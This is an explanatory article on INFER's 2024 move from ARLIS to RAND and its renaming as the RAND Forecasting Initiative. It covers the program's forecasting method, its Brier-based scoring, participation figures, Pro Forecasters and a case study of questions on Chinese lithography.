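# INFER's 2024 move to RAND and its renaming as the RAND Forecasting Initiative

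## Foretell and INFER before RAND, 2020 to 2023

INFER, short for INtegrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk, was a public crowd-forecasting program for US policymakers. It grew out of Foretell, a pilot that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) began in early 2020. The research organization RAND took over the program in February 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) that September. The program has since closed, and its site is now a permanent read-only archive.

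### Probability polls and betting markets

Crowd forecasting means collecting probability estimates from many people on questions with checkable answers and combining them into one estimate. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland ran INFER before RAND. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”* gives the example of a question about whether the 2022 Olympics would be canceled. One person puts the chance at 80%, another at 65% and a third at 90%, so the crowd forecast is their average, about 78%. Anyone can revise an estimate when news breaks, which changes the average. Forecasters also write short rationales so that readers can see why the number changed. In an opinion survey, by contrast, people answer once and are often asked what they would like to happen.

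This arrangement is a probability poll. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if the event occurs, and observers read the price as a probability. On the betting site PredictIt, where a contract can cost at most a dollar, a price of 78 cents corresponds to 78%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) recounts how the contract on Senator Debbie Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the day after an obscure pollster published a survey showing her behind, then finished that day at 70. Traders need someone to take the other side and can profit by moving the price. In a poll, nobody stakes money, every estimate enters the average, and participants are rewarded later with an accuracy score.

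The choice between polls and markets seems to matter little when the aim is to find good forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared polls and markets that ran in parallel over three seasons and found them equally effective at identifying elite forecasters for later polls. ARLIS reports that most organizations use polls, while markets are more common where real money is at stake.

Much of the confidence in polls came from a four-year tournament in forecasting geopolitical events one month to one year ahead, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The Good Judgment Project, led by University of Pennsylvania professors Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them and aggregated their judgments. But policymakers often want to know about longer periods and broader, less defined subjects, such as the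 course of US-China rivalry, and questions precise enough to have a clear outcome are usually too narrow for that. Tetlock proposed asking clusters of short-term questions that together bear on the larger one. Foretell was a simplified trial of this proposal.

### Foretell's method

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, set out the method with a worked case: what the landscape of technology and security might look like in 2025. They began with two uncertainties, whether US-China tensions would rise or fall and whether the US artificial intelligence industry would boom or decline. Crossing them gives four combinations. After consulting experts the team dropped the one with falling tensions and a declining industry as unlikely, which left three scenarios:

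- *Tense Economic-Security Balance*: tensions rise while the AI industry grows, and the industry and the Department of Defense are deeply divided.
- *Virtually Integrated*: tensions subside and the industry flourishes, with a remote and global workforce.
- *Domestic & Securitized*: tensions rise, the economy deteriorates and the AI industry leans on defense funding.

Each scenario calls for different policy. Export controls, for instance, have a different role in a virtually integrated industry than in a securitized one. A government can hedge against all three, but that is expensive, so it helps to know which is becoming more likely.

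The team then broke each scenario into predictors, the near-term trends that would come before it. Rising US-China tension is a predictor of two scenarios. Tension can't be observed directly, so the team chose metrics to represent it: the volume of US-China trade, the share of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals, the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Foretell showed forecasters the historical values of each metric and asked them to predict future ones.

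The team then compared the crowd's answer with a projection from the historical data alone. It divided the gap between them by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, so that metrics with different units and volatility could be compared, and called the result the trend departure. US trade with China in 2019 was $560 billion, $109 billion below the projection. The interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 109/71, or 1.5. For 2021 the crowd expected $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. That gap was larger in dollars, but the anomalous 2019 figure had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9.

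The last step is to take a simple average of the departures across a predictor's metrics. The four tension metrics had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.6. The figure would be 0.8 if trade had half the weight and the airspace incursions had a tenth.

In October 2020 Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students in relevant fields. Their preliminary forecasts put both US-China tensions and Defense Department investment in AI research above trend, which favored the two scenarios with rising tension over *Virtually Integrated*. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* reported this finding two days before the report came out. The two remaining scenarios were close, but a mild departure from trend in commercial AI investment favored *Tense Economic-Security Balance*.

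The finding is weaker than it may seem from the arithmetic. A trend departure measures how surprising a forecast is given past data, not how probable a scenario is. Page and colleagues declined to compute a score for whole scenarios because, with so few metrics, a second round of averaging would magnify any error in choosing and weighting them. They instead reached their verdict by reading across a table of predictors, in which the largest departure, 5.2 for remote software-engineering jobs, favored *Virtually Integrated*. They also argued that debatable technical choices should not matter much, since they were looking only for big changes. This argument is persuasive for trade and visas, but less so for defense and commercial AI investment, each of which had a departure of just 0.2.

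The method had two intended uses. Analysts who disagreed about policy could use it to find the measurable point on which they differed, and a standing set of forecasts could warn officials that events were moving toward a scenario they had already planned for. The method assumed that forecasters answered in good faith and did not adjust their forecasts to support a policy they favored. CSET also tried it on the future of the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, to arbitrate disagreement among a group of experts.

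### From Foretell to INFER

Page and colleagues had written that the method needed to scale up, with more metrics, more forecasters and more users in government. Open Philanthropy provided the money for that, recommending $7,993,780 over two years for ARLIS to develop two forecasting platforms under ARLIS's chief scientist, Adam Russell. The grants database of the foundation Good Ventures lists the award under *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security* and dates it to September 2021.

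On January 31, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022) announced to forecasters that Foretell had become the public part of a larger program, INFER. More than 2,000 people had contributed to Foretell by then, and their logins carried over. ARLIS, a university center with Defense Department funding, would run INFER with Cultivate Labs, which had built and maintained Foretell's platform. INFER kept the software and much of the crowd, but US government policymakers would define its questions, whereas CSET's researchers had drawn up Foretell's scenarios. The first questions would be about American competitiveness in AI, advanced computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change.

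ARLIS also had its own research interest. According to Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd*, the project was meant to supply federal agencies with forecasts and to study how a large group with little training in a subject can produce useful answers about it, including how far ahead such a group can predict.

INFER kept Foretell's method of breaking a large question into smaller ones, calling it "strategic question decomposition". ARLIS illustrates it with the effect of green trends on an oil and gas firm. Analysts name the key factors, such as unfavorable regulation or faster uptake of electric vehicles, then find signals for each factor that a crowd can forecast, and combine the forecasts to judge the original issue. INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022) describes applying this method to questions with horizons of ten years or more,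 on AI competitiveness, the global AI race, microelectronics and synthetic biology. Government readers received quarterly reports, plus alerts when the crowd's forecasts shifted sharply. According to INFER, they valued the rationales at least as highly as the probabilities.

On a page that it kept online into the RAND period, INFER listed three government uses for its forecasts: giving early warning of threats to national security, assessing risks to a mission or program, and deciding where to put resources. It said it supported the intelligence community, the Defense Department and the State Department, among others.

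The public site was meant to be the first of several platforms. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes platforms for different populations inside and outside government, and the year-end review promised an internal site for the whole US government in 2023. The takeover notice from the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still describes expansion to classified government sites as a future goal.

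### How the platform scored forecasts

INFER and RFI used the same two measures of accuracy. The Brier score is the squared distance between a probability forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The relative Brier score compares a forecaster with the crowd on the same question, and a score below zero means the forecaster beat the crowd. INFER called it "Net Brier Points" in 2022. By the time of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), it was called the relative Brier score, and the leaderboards generally ranked people by it.

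The Brier score has two versions with different scales. The simple version, for yes/no questions, squares one error and runs from 0 to 1. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the guide to the statistics package scoringrules, gives the general version, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. This doubles the score on a yes/no question, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. The platform evidently used the doubled scale, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded a relative score of 1.646 for one forecaster on a single yes/no question, and scores on the smaller scale cannot differ by more than 1.

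Suppose three people answer a yes/no question. Ana says 80%, Ben 70% and Carla 30%, and the crowd forecast is their mean, 60%. If the event happens, Ana's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, and the crowd's is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32. Ana's relative score is 0.08 − 0.32 = −0.24, which is negative because she did better than the crowd. Carla's Brier score is 0.98, so her relative score is 0.98 − 0.32 = 0.66, worse than the crowd's.

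| | Forecast | Brier if yes | Relative if yes | Brier if no | Relative if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0.08 | −0.24 | 1.28 | +0.56 |
| Ben | 70% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.98 | +0.26 |
| Carla | 30% | 0.98 | +0.66 | 0.18 | −0.54 |
| Crowd | 60% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

"The crowd's score" can also mean the average of everyone's individual scores, and Sempere and Lawsen use both definitions. If the event happens, the three individual scores average 0.41, while the crowd's mean forecast of 60% scores 0.32. Under the second definition, a newcomer who knows nothing and copies the 60% therefore beats the crowd by 0.09. Foretell added up relative scores across questions, so copying the crowd on every question could in principle produce a respectable total. Adding scores did avoid a different problem with ranking people by their average, which rewards strong forecasters for skipping questions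 on which the crowd is already nearly right, because the small gain would lower their average.

Comparative scoring can also discourage forecasters from sharing good sources, because doing so helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen suspected this was why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public site on the same Cultivate software, came with blank comments. Blank comments would have been a serious problem for a program whose customers wanted the reasoning. But the RFI archive lists 183,752 rationales for 200,901 forecasts over the program's whole life, or about nine for every ten forecasts, so forecasters here usually did at least write something.

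Each day of a question has its own score. A forecast stands until its author replaces it, and if someone forecasts several times in a day, only the last one counts. In the example, if the crowd climbs to 95% and Ana stays at 80%, Ana's score for each further day is 0.075 worse than the crowd's if the event happens. Days before a person's first forecast add nothing to the score, but on Sempere and Lawsen's account of the Cultivate platforms, they still count in the length of the question. If Ana joins halfway through a ten-day question, with the crowd at 60% throughout, the −0.24 shrinks to −0.12. INFER's forecasters could not withdraw from a question, but RFI later let them, and their scoring on the question stopped when they did.

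Sempere and Lawsen proved that this weighting by participation makes the scoring rule improper, meaning that forecasters don't always get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and that the question will otherwise close as a "no" after a year. The forecast for those two weeks counts in full if the event happens, because the question then closes, but it counts for only 2 of 52 weeks if the event doesn't happen. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%, for those two weeks instead of 10%.

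At least one Foretell forecaster, in the top 1%, had noticed this incentive. On a question about antitrust suits against large technology companies, this person commented that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" could come only years later, when the score would no longer matter. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that most people distort their forecasts deliberately, though they show a Good Judgment Open question on which the early consensus looks too high in this way. In the old crowd forecasts, the early numbers on "will this happen by a certain date" questions deserve the most suspicion, because the incentive fades as the deadline approaches.

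Many of the questions were about a quantity and offered ranges as answers, such as $3,000 to $3,500 a ton in an INFER question on the price of aluminum. The ordinary Brier score treats such ranges as unrelated categories. If the choices are low, middle and high and the answer is high, a forecaster who put 80% on middle and 20% on high scores 1.28, the same as one who put 80% on low and 20% on high, although the first was closer. One remedy is to split the list at each boundary, score each split as a yes/no question and average the results, which gives the first forecaster 0.64 and the second 1.28. The FAQs of 2022 and 2024 do not set out a separate rule for ordered answers in their own text, so a score on a range question is hard to interpret without knowing which calculation produced it.

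Both FAQs say that the crowd forecast will "initially" be the mean of all individual forecasts and that methods giving more weight to people with good track records will follow. The sentence is the same in both years, and neither version gives a date for the change.

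## The 2024 handover and who made the forecasts

RAND took over leadership of INFER from ARLIS in February 2024 and kept the name until September, when the platform relaunched as the RAND Forecasting Initiative at a new site address. The initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) gives both dates and describes the February step as a partnership between RAND and Cultivate Labs to rebrand the platform.

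### The transfer and the new name

The announcement of the change is dated February 9, 2024, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative rewrote it on September 9, so its wording is evidence only for September. This includes the new name, the plan for RAND analysts to forecast alongside an outside community, and the promise that Cultivate Labs would continue to support the program. Two other sources are evidence that RAND was already leading INFER before the rewrite. On an undated page from the months in between, INFER still used its old name and described itself as led by RAND with support from Cultivate Labs. The blogger Scott Alexander reported on February 19, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), that RAND was now leading INFER.

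Forecasters probably noticed little change at first, because Cultivate Labs kept running the platform and accounts and scores carried over. One forecaster's score list on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site runs from questions that closed in 2023, under ARLIS, to one that closed in June 2024. Another profile there has seasons going back to 2020 and a topic labeled "Formerly on Foretell".

ARLIS left the program, which became part of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. The division works on AI, biotechnology, climate change and strategic competition. RAND lists Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo as RFI's directors, and Jones signed as co-director in *Forecasting Like a Pro* (2024), an interview with a forecaster published two days after the September announcement. RAND (2025) called RFI a "methods center" within the division, which suggests its job was to supply a technique to other research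 projects. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) still listed RFI among the division's centers and programs in March 2026, when the division got a new head.

### Money and outside reaction

RAND gave no reason for the transfer in the rewritten announcement or in its year-end overview. INFER's *Looking back* (2023), published less than eight weeks before the February date, anticipated a third season and did not mention a new owner.

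Funding is one possible explanation for the move. ARLIS's two-year grant ran out about five months before the handover, counting from the award date that Good Ventures gives. The next known funding came in August 2024, a month before the renaming. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* records a gift of $3.4 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Matheny put it toward a forecasting platform for professional forecasters and RAND staff. The dates are consistent with a program that needed a new host when its first grant ran out, but neither the grant records nor RAND's announcements confirm this. The gift was less than half the size of ARLIS's grant, but ARLIS's grant was for two platforms.

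At the end of 2022, the Forecasting Newsletter asked where the first grant was going. It compared INFER with Metaculus, another forecasting site, which had received $5.5 million that year. It noted new hires, new teams and more contests at Metaculus, while little had visibly changed at INFER and the prizes for forecasters remained small. The newsletter allowed for innocent explanations, such as high infrastructure costs, slow spending or a large cut for the university, and said the planned government-wide site could cost a lot.

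Alexander commented on the handover in a single line in a list of links. He took RAND's involvement as a sign that "important people affiliated with the government" were becoming more interested in forecasting. This inference is weak because INFER had been working with government agencies since 2022, and the known funding for RAND's platform was philanthropic.

A clearer sign of outside interest came after the renaming. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo written for the administration that took office in 2025, proposed a new crowd-forecasting program for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It recommended that a federally funded research and development center build the pilot, and named RFI and a center at MITRE as candidates. ARLIS is a university-affiliated research center, which is a different category. The memo came from outside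 government and did not commission any work.

### Participation from 2022 to 2024

INFER and RFI published participation figures each December. The 2024 figures include January, when ARLIS still ran the program.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 33,000+ | about 43,000 | 32,565 |
| Questions | 233 | 115 | 124 |
| Countries | 25+ | 85 | 66 |
| Forecasters on a team | not given | 54% | 43%, on 114 teams |
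| Upvotes | not given | 9,000+ | 4,943 |
| Pro Forecasters | 86 | 85 | 50 |

The forecast total for 2023 is an estimate, because INFER reported only that it was 30% higher than in 2022. The 233 questions for 2022 are those that Pro Forecasters forecast on.

By these figures, activity fell by about a quarter in 2024, to roughly the level of 2022. The average question received about 260 forecasts, down from about 370, and upvotes fell by almost half. A smaller share of forecasters belonged to a team, although RFI kept INFER's paid Team Leads. Each Team Lead had to recruit at least ten active forecasters and keep them engaged.

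Two rows of the table don't show the trend reliably. The question counts add up to 472, more than the 409 questions in the archive for the whole program, presumably because some questions ran from one year into the next. The number of countries more than tripled between 2022 and 2023, but INFER reported 30% more forecasts in total and 36% more per forecaster, which implies about 4% fewer forecasters. INFER may have changed how it counted countries. RAND's *Hear from Pro Forecasters* gives a much lower figure, describing forecasters from RAND, the United States and "over a dozen countries".

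The drop in forecasts may be due more to the loss of Pro Forecasters than to declining public interest. In 2022 INFER had more than 2,500 users, of whom just over 900 were active. The 86 Pros made nearly 20,000 of the 33,000 forecasts, or about 60%, averaging around 230 each, compared with about 16 for the other active forecasters. At that rate, losing 35 Pros between 2023 and 2024 would account for about 8,000 of the estimated 10,000 fewer forecasts. This is a rough estimate because RAND's overview doesn't include the number of active forecasters in 2024 or a separate forecast total for the Pros.

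### Pro Forecasters

Foretell already had a Pro program before RAND became involved, and Russell promised to expand it when INFER began. Under RAND, most Pros earned their place through past performance on the site. In *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative also offered a few places to people who had ranked in the top 50 on a similar site, and to specialists in a priority subject, who needed no forecasting experience.

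Pros received $200 a month for eight to ten hours' work, or $20 to $25 an hour. They had to forecast at least every two weeks, write careful rationales and take on questions that RFI assigned, especially those with little activity or an approaching deadline. Fifty Pros at this rate would cost at most $120,000 a year, about 7% of the yearly value of the Open Philanthropy gift.

RAND claimed that the Pros "consistently" beat the crowd in the 2024 season. Its evidence was a chart of the Pro team's cumulative relative Brier score, in which each point adds the effect of one more resolved question. The line trends downward, so the Pros did better than the crowd overall.

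A cumulative line can't show that the Pros beat the crowd consistently, though. Suppose they beat the crowd by 0.20 on the first and sixth of ten questions and lose by 0.02 on each of the others. Their total ends at −0.24 and the line slopes downward overall, even though they lost on eight of the ten questions. RAND's overview does not include the question-by-question scores needed to rule this out.

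Readers also can't work out the size of a typical advantage from a cumulative score unless they know the number of questions. INFER gave the Pros' relative score for 2022 as −0.779. This is unlikely to be an average per question, because the crowd's average Brier score would then have been at least 0.779, worse than the 0.5 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every yes/no question. If it is a total, and half of the Pros' 233 questions had resolved, the advantage was less than 0.01 per question, which is about what a forecaster gains by saying 81% instead of 80% about an event that happens.

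RAND picked the Pros for their past accuracy, so they should do better than average unless their earlier scores were luck. A continued lead is evidence that some of their skill was real, but not that the payments, training or meetings with experts improved it. RFI also admitted Pros throughout the season, so unless the chart left out scores from before they joined, it would include some of the good results that got them in.

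Some of the Pros' lead may come from fresher forecasts. Pros had to return regularly, whereas up to 40% of INFER's forecasters in 2023 never updated a forecast. When news made an event more likely, old estimates could keep the crowd's average down after the Pros had raised theirs. Fresher forecasts would still be useful to a policymaker, but updating regularly is a different skill from judging the evidence better.

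The comparison understates any lead the Pros had over the other forecasters, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative included the Pros' forecasts in the crowd's. Suppose equal numbers of Pros and other forecasters say 80% and 60%, which puts the crowd at 70%. If the event happens, the Pros' forecast scores 0.08, the crowd's 0.18 and the others' 0.32. The Pros lead the crowd by 0.10 but the other forecasters by 0.24. This makes it quite believable that the Pros were ahead over the whole season, particularly as INFER had reported the same for 2022, but how often they were ahead, and why, is much less certain.

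### RAND staff and their mentors

RAND staff began forecasting on the platform as a group in September 2024. INFER's crowd forecast had offered policymakers an outside perspective, but RFI's combined the forecasts of outsiders with those of analysts at RAND, which was using the results. RAND did not report how many staff took part in 2024, so their influence on the average is unknown.

A few forecasters had already joined the staff. Lennart Heim said in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* that he began on Foretell, where he was a forecasting "ambassador" and met with a group every two weeks to work on forecasts. He continued through INFER and RFI and became a Pro Forecaster. He also worked at RAND from January 2024, the month before the handover, to December 2025, researching the computing power needed for advanced AI. Heim said that forecasting had shown him the growing importance of computing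 power before Nvidia's share price reflected it. He also assigned Tetlock's advice for aspiring "superforecasters" to a class on AI governance at RAND's graduate school.

Jordan Despanie, whom Jones interviewed in September 2024, took a similar path. He started on PredictIt, moved to INFER in November 2022 after US regulators acted against the betting site, and became a Pro before joining RAND as a technology and security policy fellow. RAND used both interviews to work out how to recruit and train forecasters among its own staff.

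RAND then hired six Pros as adjuncts to do some of that training. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Meet the RFI Adjuncts* (2025) names them as Scott Eastman, Karen Hagar, Trent Hesslink, Marc Koehler, Geoff Odlum and Tamara Savage. They joined RAND's Defense and Political Science Department to mentor teams of staff, coach them on the platform and collaborate on research, while continuing to forecast as Pros. Eastman expected the Pros to learn from RAND's subject experts and the researchers to become better forecasters.

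RAND staff put the training into practice in an internal "mini tournament" that ran from May through September 2025. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* is an interview with Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score over the whole period, and Chris Adams, who wrote the best rationale in September. Both started from historical data. A mentor had advised Matveyenko to enter the base rate (how often similar events had happened before) as a first forecast and adjust it later. When news pointed to a big change, Matveyenko at first moved the forecast only about a third of the way, so an estimate of 20% that seemed headed for 80% would go to 40%. Adams built a trend for the area burned by wildfires in July, then raised it because the official climate outlook was hotter and drier than usual.

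They also described limits. Much of the training dealt with yes/no questions, and Matveyenko said many participants struggled with questions that had five possible answers. Adams updated forecasts every second Friday and had no time to follow the people who did so daily. Matveyenko thought the method could sharpen research but had not yet used RFI's forecasts directly in any. These are two winners' impressions, and RAND published no scores with them comparing its staff with the Pros or the public.

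## What RAND asked the crowd, 2024 to 2026

Under ARLIS, INFER's announced subjects were mostly technological, including AI competitiveness, the global AI race and microelectronics. Foretell had earlier worked on the Defense Department's relations with Silicon Valley. In late September 2024, a few weeks after the renaming, the RAND Forecasting Initiative listed five open topics: Iran, the Russia-Ukraine war, international diplomacy and conflict, science and technology, and AI.

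### AI's share of the questions

INFER was already asking a lot about geopolitics before the move, although these headings suggest a turn from technology to geopolitics. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists monthly reports from June to September 2023, each divided into Asia-Pacific, Europe and Eurasia, and the Near East. It also lists five alerts from May 2022 to January 2023, each about a sharp change in a forecast. Two were about semiconductors (plans for chip factories and China's chip production), and the others were about protests in Russia, protests in Lebanon and the Brothers of Italy party.

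One forecaster's score list on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site shows a similar mix of topics in INFER's last months under ARLIS. It has eight different questions that ended between September 2023 and early January 2024. Six were about war and diplomacy, such as whether China would attack Taiwan in the next six months. The other two were about AI: whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2023, and whether a song with AI-generated vocals would pass 10 million streams on Spotify.

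For late September 2024 there are counts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative question list had these topic labels:

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| International diplomacy and conflict | 31 |
| Iran | 18 |
| Science and technology | 14 |
| AI | 4 |
| Russia-Ukraine war | 4 |
| Microelectronics | 2 |
| China's politics and relations | 1 |

Some questions probably had more than one label, so adding the counts may not give the total number of questions. But there were at least 31, so questions labeled AI made up at most 4 in 31, or 13%. That share excludes microelectronics and any AI-related questions that RFI filed only under science and technology. The count also covers only one moment, and the leaderboard on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* page shows that one forecaster had already answered 21 questions in the topic.

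The RAND Forecasting Initiative was still asking about AI in 2025. A sign-up page listed two current subjects, global competition in AI and geopolitical events. It listed synthetic biology and climate change as "coming soon", although in January 2022 INFER had promised questions on biotechnology and climate.

Around December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Quickfire Forecasts*, a rotating set of short-term questions for practicing judgment, included eight questions on subjects from Sudan's civil war to carbon taxes. On the two about AI, the crowd gave a 3% chance that the US Food and Drug Administration would authorize a medical device using a large language model by the end of March 2026, and a 13% chance that the US government would adopt new export controls explicitly targeting frontier AI development by the end of July.

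Other AI questions open that month were also about US policy. The crowd put the chance of substantive federal AI legislation before 2026 at 1%, according to one forecaster's *Forecasted Questions* page from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Another forecaster's page listed a question on export controls for AI chips and cloud computing. A *Forecasted Questions* page from early 2026 listed questions on telecommunications standards and a possible Middle Eastern security agreement.

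RFI's training and outreach covered a wider range of subjects. In interviews with RAND, the two winners of the 2025 staff tournament recalled questions on measles cases, wildfires, the Space Force budget, electric vehicle batteries and Vladimir Putin's hold on office, but none on AI. RAND gave North Korean nuclear tests, coups in Africa and Russia's economic growth as example topics from a 21-question student contest that RFI ran with Metaculus.

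AI was probably a minority subject both before and after the move. It accounted for two of the eight questions in the forecaster's list from 2023 and two of the eight in the Quickfire set two years later. Neither set is a representative sample, and none of this evidence shows that AI's share fell. Measuring a change would require counting questions by topic, using the same method for both periods.

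### From a policy need to a question

There was a clearer change in who requested the questions. US government policymakers had defined INFER's questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) says it took requests from RAND researchers as well as policymakers and, like INFER, used strategic decomposition to turn them into narrower questions.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative described five such projects at the end of 2024. One was the study of Chinese lithography described below. The others were:

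- *Russian disinformation in Germany.* RAND's information warfare researchers wanted a one-year outlook on Russian influence, particularly around the 2025 elections. A shift in German opinion could affect support for Ukraine.
- *African security.* Marie Jones and the RAND researcher Alex Gerber planned to use forecasts on security and democratic government in public commentaries.
- *Global hotspots.* A US government sponsor wanted forecasts on economic crises in South America and Africa, hostile action in the South China and Yellow Seas, the conflict in Syria, and China's AI technology.
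- *Biological risk.* A RAND project was studying the long-term danger of pandemics and other disasters caused by human bioengineering. Its questions were to start in 2025.

AI was the main reason for one project and part of the reason for another. The hotspots project was meant to help officials understand unlikely events with severe consequences, which are difficult for a crowd to forecast. Chris Adams, one of the staff tournament's winners, told RAND that questions about extremely unlikely events "often yield little practical value". Adams gave a question about Venezuela and Guyana as an example, and preferred asking how many drones Americans would register to asking whether there would be a drone strike.

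The scoring supports part of this objection. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0002 and a forecast of 3% has a score of 0.0018. The gap is so small that it would take a great many questions to learn which forecaster had better judgment. But an official preparing for a disaster may care a lot whether its chance is 1% or 3%. So the forecasts could be useful to the sponsor, even though a single season could hardly show whether they were accurate.

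### Why lithography matters for AI chips

Photolithography is the chipmaking step that uses light to transfer a pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print smaller features, which allows more transistors on a chip. Two kinds of photolithography machine are important for AI chips.

The most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called argon fluoride immersion or ArFi, use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, which a thin layer of very pure water focuses further. Low, Turner and Dean explain in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026), written for The Substrate and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that manufacturers can use these machines to make chips at the "7 nm" node by repeating the patterning steps. A node is a generation of chip technology, and smaller numbers are more advanced.

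The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) describes how extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines work. High-powered lasers hit tin droplets 25 microns wide and turn them into plasma, which gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Most materials, including air, absorb this light, so the machine guides it with special mirrors in a vacuum. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes EUV machines for mass production, after spending more than €6 billion over 17 years.

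Under US pressure, the Netherlands blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and none has entered China since. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, but later export controls stopped many advanced models. Low and colleagues say that China's most advanced production is still at 7 nm, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reached in 2018, and that TSMC now makes 2 nm chips. Chinese DUV machines would let China make more AI chips without depending on Dutch exports, and EUV machines would let it make better ones.

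*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), discusses Xizhi, a Chinese machine that draws circuits directly on the wafer with an electron beam. CSIS argues that advanced chipmaking needs both precision and high throughput, meaning many wafers an hour, and that only EUV provides both.

INFER had asked about the industry before. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* lithography machine (2022) drew 284 forecasts from 60 people. The company's existing machines could make chips only at the much older 90 nm node. The initiative's *What percentage of ASML's lithography sales will be to the United States* (2022) drew 332 forecasts from 62 people. A product page could settle the Shanghai question and ASML's annual results could settle the sales question, but RAND's researchers wanted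 to know something harder to check.

### The 2024 lithography questions

Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, worked with the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) on two questions as part of a study of US export controls. Dang told RFI that the project started with the broad effects of the controls and narrowed to China's short-term options. China could develop its own equipment, form joint ventures with foreign firms, hire away skilled engineers, reverse-engineer existing machines, or use theft and front companies. Dang then focused on whether China could produce its own lithography machines by a certain date, because the export controls explicitly target them.

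The questions were:

| | DUV (ArFi) | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum throughput | 140 wafers an hour | 90 wafers an hour |
| Deadline | before January 1, 2026 | before January 1, 2030 |
| Final crowd forecast | 37% yes | 45% yes |

Both questions opened on October 22, 2024 and accepted forecasts until November 30. Eight days after they opened, RFI added an explanation of the thresholds, each of which was roughly half the throughput of a recent ASML model. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), a machine also had to come from an organization based in China, and machines used only for research, prototypes or demonstrations would not count.

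Decomposing the broad question made it answerable but lost some of what Dang wanted to learn. A "yes" would not show which of the five routes China had taken. The criteria set no minimum share of Chinese parts, so a machine with imported optics could count, even though Dang was studying how far China could free itself from foreign suppliers. But RFI asked forecasters to consider the routes, and their written reasons could supply some of the missing information.

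RFI did not score either question, "due to stakeholder interest in a longer time horizon". This reason makes sense for the EUV question, which could have stayed open for more than five years, but it is less convincing for the DUV question. RFI's Iran topic was due to close on the same date as the DUV deadline, so a 14-month horizon was not too long for the platform.

Because the questions were not scored, a good answer would not improve a forecaster's ranking, so forecasters had less reason to research carefully. But they also had no incentive to overstate the chance of an early "yes", as Sempere and Lawsen found they did under the platform's scoring of questions with deadlines.

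### The comparison with a Delphi panel

Dang's team planned from the start to compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. RAND's published study, *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*, compares crowd forecasting with the Delphi method. In a Delphi exercise, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can revise in further rounds. A crowd platform also lets people read each other's reasons and revise, but is open to many more people and has no fixed rounds.

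ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), dates the study to May 7, 2026. It reports that the Delphi group was slightly more accurate and emphasized how little time China had to make the leap. Both groups identified similar factors. The study recommended continued data collection and more training for forecasters.

Only the DUV question could provide evidence about accuracy by then, because the EUV deadline was still more than three years away. The public evidence points to a "no" on DUV. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware examined a report that five Chinese immersion machines would go to chipmakers that year for testing on production lines, not for volume output. The companies had not confirmed the report or disclosed the machines' throughput. Even the 140 wafers an hour in RFI's question is only 42% of the 330 that ASML's current flagship immersion machine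 processes.

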